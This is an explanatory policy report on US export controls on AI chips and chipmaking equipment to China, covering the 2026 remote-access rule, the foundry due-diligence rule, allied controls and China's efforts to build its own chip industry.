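Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could charge a 25 percent tariff on them. The licence conditions in the January rule do not include this payment. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a tariff on chips entering the country avoids that ban, at least in form.

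### Many approvals, few shipments

Under the new policy, BIS approved far more chips for China than were shipped. Records released by a House committee show that it approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, in entries labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

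Beijing also required import approval, which caused part of the delay. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first H200s reached ByteDance and the internet company Tencent in August. James adds that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. This requirement seems inconsistent with the January policy unless the chips went to Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China.

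Sales then rose before stopping. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a republished Reuters report, says Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

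The licensing policy still seems to be in place, because on 2 December Rhodium Group treated a rollback of H200 licences as something Washington might yet do. Nvidia could therefore resume sales without a new rule if it has valid licences and China allows customers to import the chips.

It is less clear how strictly BIS would review new applications. Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to a report in The Information summarised in Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). If that is accurate, the large number of approvals is little evidence of how well the applications met the conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* makes the more basic objection that the sales help China develop better frontier models by giving it high-end chips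 it could not otherwise obtain.

### Why renting was legal

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia H100 chip could rent one in another country, sending it data and receiving results over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley.

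Chinese companies began renting remote access to advanced chips early on. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* says iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, used cloud providers and other third parties to rent access to Nvidia's A100. The Institute for Security and Technology calls renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips.

### The new rule on remote access

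The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the 2009 position. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent too much computing power to Chinese companies, but BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power, meaning more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is also covered. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies worldwide, and the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

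Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent wants to buy 2,000 H100s and rent half of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer. The 1,000 rented chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, which is over the limit. If the supplier knows of the plan, it needs a licence under section 744.24 before shipping any chips for that data centre. If the Malaysian company rented out only 700 chips, the total would be about 11.1 million and section 744.24 would not apply.

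According to Morrison Foerster, switching from a permitted use to renting above the threshold after delivery also needs a licence, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a large rental between connected sites, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they function as one.

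It is less clear whether the total applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. Wiley refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the total applies to all of them combined, 20 small companies renting 40 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit.

Data centres already providing more than the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". An operator that loses access to American suppliers still has its existing chips, but cannot add more or replace them with newer models. Morrison Foerster also mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products an app shows its users.

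### What 12 million TPP can do

The limit of 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP) is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, at about 15,800 TPP each, or about 95 standard eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is only about 330 chips.

To see what such a cluster could train, take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the scale that California law uses to define a frontier model. TPP includes the bit length, so it has to be divided by 16 to find the number of 16-bit operations the cluster can perform each second:

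12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster would achieve 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the run would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10.6 years

Training with 8-bit numbers could cut this to about five years, which is still far too long to be practical. Finishing in 90 days with 16-bit numbers would require about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold.

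The rule therefore covers many customers besides the developers of frontier models. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to adapt an existing model, or to answer its users' questions, is over the limit even though it could not train a leading model with them. A university group or start-up that rents a few dozen chips is well below the limit, unless the data centre has to add up the chips rented by all its Chinese customers.

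One reasonable argument for setting the threshold this low is that a Chinese developer could rent chips at several sites. Renting 750 H100s at each of ten sites would give it 7,500, enough for 10²⁶ operations in about a year if they could work as one cluster. Connecting the sites for that purpose would probably make them "linked" and put them over the threshold. But the developer could still use the sites separately to run finished models or try out ideas, since neither requires a single cluster. If the threshold were ten times as high, the same ten sites would provide 75,000 chips.

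The low threshold also seems inconsistent with the H200 policy. If all 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China were H200s, their combined TPP would be more than 1,100 times what a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Washington approved the sale of chips that it could not easily take back, while restricting much smaller rentals that an operator could cut off at any time.

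### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the end customer is. The government says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to unauthorised destinations, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In the Malaysian example, the supplier would need a licence under this part of the rule even if it had no Chinese customers.

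The five-country licence requirement excludes companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if they are the final recipient or user of the chips, although the exporter must report the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a local competitor needs. Morrison Foerster describes this exclusion only as part of the five-country requirement, so section 744.24 would still apply to an American company that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

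Like the AI Diffusion Rule, this part of the November rule aims to control chips in countries that might pass them on, but it covers five extra countries instead of most of the world and sets no national quotas. The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Reasons and objections

According to the rule's text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. BIS presents the change as aligning the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments. This justification is convincing for large training clusters, because whether a developer owned or rented the chips makes little difference to the trained model. It is weaker for a threshold that also catches companies with a few hundred newer chips.

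Data-centre operators have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, track how much computing power Chinese customers use and work out which of their sites count as linked. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of adding up sites are key issues for companies to raise with BIS, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

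Existing operators can also complain that the government changed its position. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require bona fide operators to stop using advanced chips. Less than six months later, some of the same operators had 90 days to obtain a licence. But "until further notice" was a warning that the arrangement might not last.

A broader objection is that controls on remote access will hurt American companies. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, which predates the November rule, argues that such measures would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as in rival countries. As chief executive of Nvidia, Jensen Huang made a similar argument about chip sales, saying that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Both arguments depend on what Chinese customers would do instead. If they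 switched to Chinese chips, American companies would lose revenue to Chinese chipmakers. If there were too few Chinese chips to replace the American ones, the controls would also reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, as they are meant to do.

The rule may be less stable because of how it was made. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it during a dispute over Commerce's slow response to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and BIS now has to enforce it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." China's threat of countermeasures, reported in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026), also gives the White House a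 reason to bargain over the rule.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could give BIS direct authority over remote access, which the agency now has to control indirectly through the supply of chips. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of controlled items over the internet or a cloud service.

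The difference matters most for data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover a chip that never leaves the United States, even if a Chinese company rents it. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill is meant to extend export controls to some foreign use of computing power hosted in the United States.

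The Senate version, S. 3519, has backing from Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Associated Press report describes other Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips sold to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on supplies to Chinese chipmakers.

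A law would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, and congressional review of licences would limit a president's freedom to trade chip sales for Chinese concessions. But any of these bills that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

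## How does the United States limit China's ability to make advanced chips?

Besides chips themselves, the United States restricts the machines, design software, memory, spare parts and skilled staff that a Chinese factory needs to make advanced chips. It does this because a chip gives its buyer a fixed amount of computing power, while a machine that makes chips keeps producing them for ten years or more.

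To see the difference, suppose a lithography machine exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, for about 1.75 million exposures a year. If each wafer of AI chips needs 35 exposures, the machine can handle 50,000 wafers a year. If each wafer holds 60 large processors and 30 percent of them work, that makes 900,000 processors a year, slightly more than the number of chips BIS approved for China in the six months to May 2026. The factory would need many other machines, and its processors would be weaker than Nvidia's, but it could make another 900,000 the following year.

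Tool controls take longer to work than chip controls. They leave existing machines in Chinese factories, and customers who expect a ban can stockpile.

The October 2022 controls covered chipmaking equipment and some activities of "U.S. persons", according to the official text quoted in Visual Compliance's *Recent Changes to Master List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the equipment rules a year later. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to more machines and to high-bandwidth memory.

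### Lithography

The finest detail a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

smallest feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on how well the factory runs the process. A good factory might achieve a k of 0.3. With that k, an immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine, which has water between its lens and the wafer, can print features of about 43 nanometres, because it uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of 1.35. A standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has an aperture of 0.33, so it can print features of about 12 nanometres.

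ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government, under American pressure, let the company's export licence lapse in 2019.

DUV machines are harder to control. A factory can get below the 43-nanometre limit by splitting a fine pattern into two or more coarser ones and printing them in turn, a technique called multiple patterning. Each extra pass takes time and causes more defects, but the method allowed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to make "7-nanometre" processors for Huawei without EUV. (The name refers to a generation of chips, not to the size of any part.) The same machines print ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

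### Etching, deposition and design software

Exposure marks out the pattern. Etching machines then cut it into the material below, usually with an electrically charged gas, and deposition machines add new films, some only a few atoms thick. A factory repeats this cycle for every layer of the chip. Multiple patterning requires extra etching and deposition, so a Chinese factory without EUV needs more of these machines to process the same number of wafers. The main suppliers are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

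BIS aims its equipment controls at the production of "advanced-node" chips, which for processors means roughly the 16-nanometre generation and newer. Factories that make older chips can still buy a lot of equipment. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception in the December 2024 rule that permits limited exports to less advanced factories under strict conditions. This protects American sales in a large market, but BIS then has to know what happens inside a factory after delivery, because many machines work equally well on an older production line and a newer one next door.

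Chip designers depend on software to arrange billions of transistors and test the design before a factory makes it. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA supply most of this software. In August 2022 BIS introduced an export control on software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest chips. In May 2025 it sent the three suppliers letters that required licences for a much wider range of sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July as part of a trade deal.

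The December 2024 rule also clarified the controls on software keys, the codes that unlock a program. A Chinese company that already has a copy of the software cannot keep using it if the supplier is not allowed to renew the key.

### High-bandwidth memory

The December 2024 rule controls high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of a memory stack. A stack of HBM2E, which reached the market around 2020, delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres, or about 4.2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, so the rule covers even memory that is several generations old.

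BIS applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule to this memory, so SK Hynix and Samsung must comply even without a matching South Korean control.

The memory control covers stacks sold separately. Once a manufacturer has joined memory to a processor, the controls on the processor apply instead. Each licensed H200 that reaches China therefore contains advanced memory that a Chinese chipmaker could not buy for its own processors.

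### Servicing and American staff

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance because parts such as lasers and pumps wear out, and small errors in alignment can ruin a wafer. A government that controls parts and servicing therefore keeps some influence over machines that are already in China. American toolmakers need a licence to supply parts to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML still services machines there.

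The October 2022 rule also requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory develop or produce advanced chips, even if every item they work with is outside US jurisdiction. American toolmakers withdrew staff from some Chinese factories within days.

A year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or close partner countries, unless the companies are majority Chinese-owned. The exemption could cover an American engineer at ASML but not one at SMIC. It avoids penalising allied companies for employing Americans, but makes the rule less useful for stopping foreign toolmakers from servicing Chinese factories.

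### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

A Chinese company can avoid all these obstacles if a foreign factory makes its chips. In 2023 and 2024 Huawei obtained millions of dies, the bare processors for its Ascend AI chips, from TSMC, although American rules had cut off its access to TSMC in 2020. The orders came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing business with Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, had trouble checking orders. Earlier guidance had told them to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance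 threshold. Contracts could prevent a foundry from examining a customer's design, and performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway. A customer could also send the dies to another company, which could combine them into a more powerful product.

The new rule relies on two things that are easier to verify: the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. It works as follows:

1. **Check the process.** The rule covers logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one.
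2. **Presume that the chip is controlled.** BIS treats a chip that meets this test as an advanced AI chip for data centres, whatever the customer says about it.
3. **Look for a way to rebut the presumption.** The foundry can rely on the designer's status, or on a transistor count that either the foundry or an approved packaging company has confirmed.
4. **Apply for a licence if none of these is available.** The foundry then needs one for any destination or customer to which the controls on advanced AI chips apply.

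A chip designer qualifies if BIS has vetted and "approved" it. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other designers can be "authorised" for a time if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent and give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry reports on these designers to BIS every quarter. It must also investigate warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer that seems to be paying too much.

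Authorised status was meant to be temporary. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the cut-off to 31 December 2026 through its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). After that date, a designer has the status for only 180 days after applying for approval. BIS expected the extension to allow about 20 more designers to gain approval.

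A foundry that packages the chip itself can instead confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, as long as the packaging takes place outside China and other embargoed countries. Products without high-bandwidth memory have an alternative test, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Their limits rise over time to 35 billion and then 40 billion transistors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. The count covers the whole package, so a customer can't lower it by splitting a processor into several small dies and joining them later.

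An approved packaging company can give the same confirmation. BIS initially approved 24 such companies, including TSMC and Samsung, which also run foundries. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that there is no equivalent list of approved foundries. Even a foundry with a good record must therefore check each order.

In May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Because the foundry rule was linked to it, foundries could not be sure whether they still had to make the foundry rule's checks before sending unpackaged dies to designers outside China. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House called for enforcement. BIS resolved the uncertainty in November 2026 by amending the foundry rule and keeping it in force.

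### Who lost the transistor-count routes

The November 2026 rule made it harder for some designers to have advanced chips made abroad. A foundry can no longer rely on its own transistor count or an approved packager's if the designer is in China, Russia or another country in the groups BIS considers risky. The same applies to designers in Malaysia and the four other countries where the rule introduced a licence requirement, as 이 explained in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), a report in a South Korean trade paper. Nor can a foundry rely on these counts if the designer is a Chinese company's European subsidiary.

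A Malaysian start-up might want a Taiwanese foundry to make a chip with 20 billion transistors. Before 19 November, the foundry could ship the chip to Malaysia without a licence if an approved packager confirmed the transistor count. Now either BIS must approve the start-up as a designer or the foundry must get a licence. A German start-up with no Chinese parent can still rely on a packager's count.

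BIS does not approve chip designers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so the presumption appears to cover all their chips made with a 16-nanometre or newer process, including phone chips far below the AI threshold. A Taiwanese foundry could still make a phone chip for an unlisted Shanghai company without a licence, but only with an older process.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The Sophgo orders are a good reason to distrust what an unknown designer says about its chips, but a weaker reason to reject a transistor count that an approved packager has checked. The argument for rejecting even a checked count is that a company could order many small chips and use them together, which 이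 describes as the practice Washington wants to stop.

Law-abiding companies bear much of the burden. According to 이, smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count routes. 이 also expects Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies to suffer. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean.

### What depends on allied governments

Besides its EUV machines, ASML makes most of the world's immersion DUV machines, and Japan's Nikon makes the rest. Japanese companies also supply etching, deposition and wafer-coating equipment.

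Japan and the Netherlands control advanced chipmaking equipment under their own laws, but their rules are narrower than the American ones. Both mainly list types of machine that need a licence. American rules also depend on which factory will use the equipment, so BIS can block an ordinary machine or part because of where it is going. Neither country has an equivalent of the American rule on citizens who work in Chinese factories. Even so, the United States exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands from the new extraterritorial controls in its December 2024 rule, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan.

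American licensing also matters to South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that use American machines. At the end of 2025, BIS replaced the companies' open-ended permission to import these machines with annual licences for 2026. Taiwan moved closer to the American position in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers after the TSMC affair.

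Chinese chipmakers bought heavily from all the main equipment suppliers as export controls expanded. A House committee investigation found that ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sold about $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024. That was 39 percent of their combined revenue, and 66 percent more than in 2022. Most of these sales were legal. They show that the controls had not cut China off from foreign equipment, but they do not measure its advanced capacity, because many of the machines went to factories that make older chips.

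ASML seems to have become less dependent on sales to China recently. Chinese customers provided about a fifth of its revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), compared with 36 percent in 2024. Tighter controls may explain part of the fall, but Chinese buyers had also stockpiled machines in earlier years, and demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere has grown quickly.

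### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress want to close the gaps by pressuring allied governments. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The proposed MATCH Act targets immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business.

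The ban on servicing would probably have the quickest effect, because it would reduce what existing machines can produce. It would also give Chinese factories a strong reason to develop their own parts and repair skills, and would remove foreign engineers who can see how the machines are being used.

The Dutch government wants to stop the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" and objected to its reach into other countries. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on controls through consultation.

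These objections are mainly about who decides on the restrictions, since the Netherlands already restricts some of the same machines. Dutch officials also have a commercial interest in ASML's sales. American toolmakers have the opposite interest, because when Dutch or Japanese companies can sell equipment that American companies can't, the American companies lose orders without China being weakened.

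Supporters of the MATCH Act have tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of 2026. IO+ reports that Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego has said the MATCH Act is too broad and may not be ready in time. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington in the second week of December to try to block it. Like the other pending bills, the MATCH Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

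## How does China reduce its dependence on American chips?

China finances its own chip industry and steers customers towards it. Since mid-2025 it has also kept out many of the American chips that Washington allows companies to sell. In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a republished Reuters report.

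### How the import restrictions developed

China made its first public move on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. Its notice gave no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that there was one. The notice cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and a bill to require this was already before Congress.

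Officials then pressured buyers. Bloomberg reported on 12 August 2025 that they had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. On 17 September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. On 5 November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

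Beijing has sent contradictory signals about the H200. In January 2026, the week BIS opened case-by-case licensing, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. Hardly any had arrived by July. That month, according to a report in The Information summarised by AsiaOne, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training models. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

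### What companies can buy now

As of November 2026, Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import H200s, and they have received it only for small quantities. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies have obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips, so further imports would have to come from existing stocks. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the licensed chips that must stay outside the mainland are of little use for now because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking.

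The size of the Hong Kong stockpile is uncertain. At $30,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales were only $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, and very few chips shipped before July. Sales through intermediaries might explain part of the gap.

Chinese companies are also trying to buy weaker Nvidia products that need no American licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese government may still block the cards from entering the country.

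Most of these restrictions do not appear in any published rule. The summons of July 2025 is on the public record, but the instructions on the H20, the data-centre policy and the H200 limits are known only from people who described them to journalists. Private guidance is easy to reverse, and other governments have no text to challenge at the World Trade Organization. It also leaves companies unsure what is allowed. A buyer that ordered H200s after the reported approval in January could have waited seven months or more for delivery.

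### Money, procurement and cheap power

The Chinese state invests in chips mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The finance ministry and state-owned banks are among its investors. The fund buys shares in companies, including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, so it can support factories that would not attract enough private money. Its record is mixed. Anti-corruption investigators detained several of its managers in 2022, and some chip projects backed by local governments collapsed without producing anything.

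Procurement rules create customers for Chinese chip companies. A State Council notice gives products made in China a 20 percent price advantage in government tenders from 1 January 2026. If one supplier offers imported servers for 100 million yuan and another offers Chinese-made servers for 120 million, officials evaluate the second bid as 96 million, and it wins on price. The advantage depends on where a product is made, not on who owns the manufacturer. Separate approved lists steer government bodies towards Chinese processors and software. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that officials had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to these lists.

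Some provinces also subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut these data centres' power bills by up to half, and that data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than the H20 for the same output. Even at the top of that range, a data centre that paid half price would spend 25 percent less on power than one using H20s at full price.

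The subsidies fit an older plan to move computing to western China, where land and power are cheap. MERICS describes a related network, run by the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab with Huawei, that distributes computing power like a public utility and lets developers use different kinds of chips in scattered locations. MERICS also warned that local governments might build too many computing centres with too little coordination, since more than 30 cities were building or planning them by March 2023.

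In December 2025 Reuters reported that China was requiring chipmakers seeking approval for new production lines to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. Officials had not published this requirement, and they relaxed it for advanced lines where Chinese machines were not available. The policy brings orders to toolmakers such as Naura, which sells etching and deposition machines, and gives them a chance to improve their products in working factories. Chipmakers may produce less while they learn to use less proven machines.

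### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects the same 2026 total. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* describes a smaller earlier plan, reported by Bloomberg, to make about 600,000 910C chips and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. Each current Ascend chip combines two processor dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 chips.

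Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory available for each model:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

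Together, the 1.5 million chips have the rated computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. The 950DT, Huawei's best current model, has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It reads memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, slightly faster than an H100. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's much more powerful B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers over three times as much arithmetic per dollar. The Huawei chip is therefore a reasonable purchase for some inference work but a poor one for training.

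Huawei cannot meet demand even at higher prices. It recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by The Straits Times. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year's production. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admits that supply is still short.

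### SMIC's advanced capacity

SMIC makes most of China's advanced processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and newer chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis called these figures conservative. Most of SMIC's total capacity is for older kinds of chip. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, puts the total at 1.12 million wafers a month, counted in an older, smaller wafer size. The 60,000 wafers forecast for 2026 are equivalent to about 135,000 of these smaller wafers, or 12 percent of the total.

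Capacity says little about output unless the share of working dies is known. A simple model treats defects as randomly scattered:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Huawei probably made the dies in the Ascend 950 smaller than those in the 910C because a larger share of smaller dies work. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone processors with an area of 137 square millimetres work, which implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that defect rate, only 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's roughly 400-square-millimetre dies.

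If 35 percent of dies work, a wafer would yield about 50 good Ascend 950 dies, enough for 25 chips. Huawei would need about 3,600 wafers a month to make the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate, a small part of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecasts. If the yield were a third as high, Huawei would still need fewer than 11,000 wafers a month. This supports Epoch AI's view that memory limits Huawei more than SMIC does.

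Smaller designers may instead be limited by their access to SMIC's factories. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this access is a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it competes for wafers with Huawei, which needs them for phones as well as AI. SMIC's production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from bare wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Much of the capacity added in the second half of 2026 will therefore produce no finished chips until 2027.

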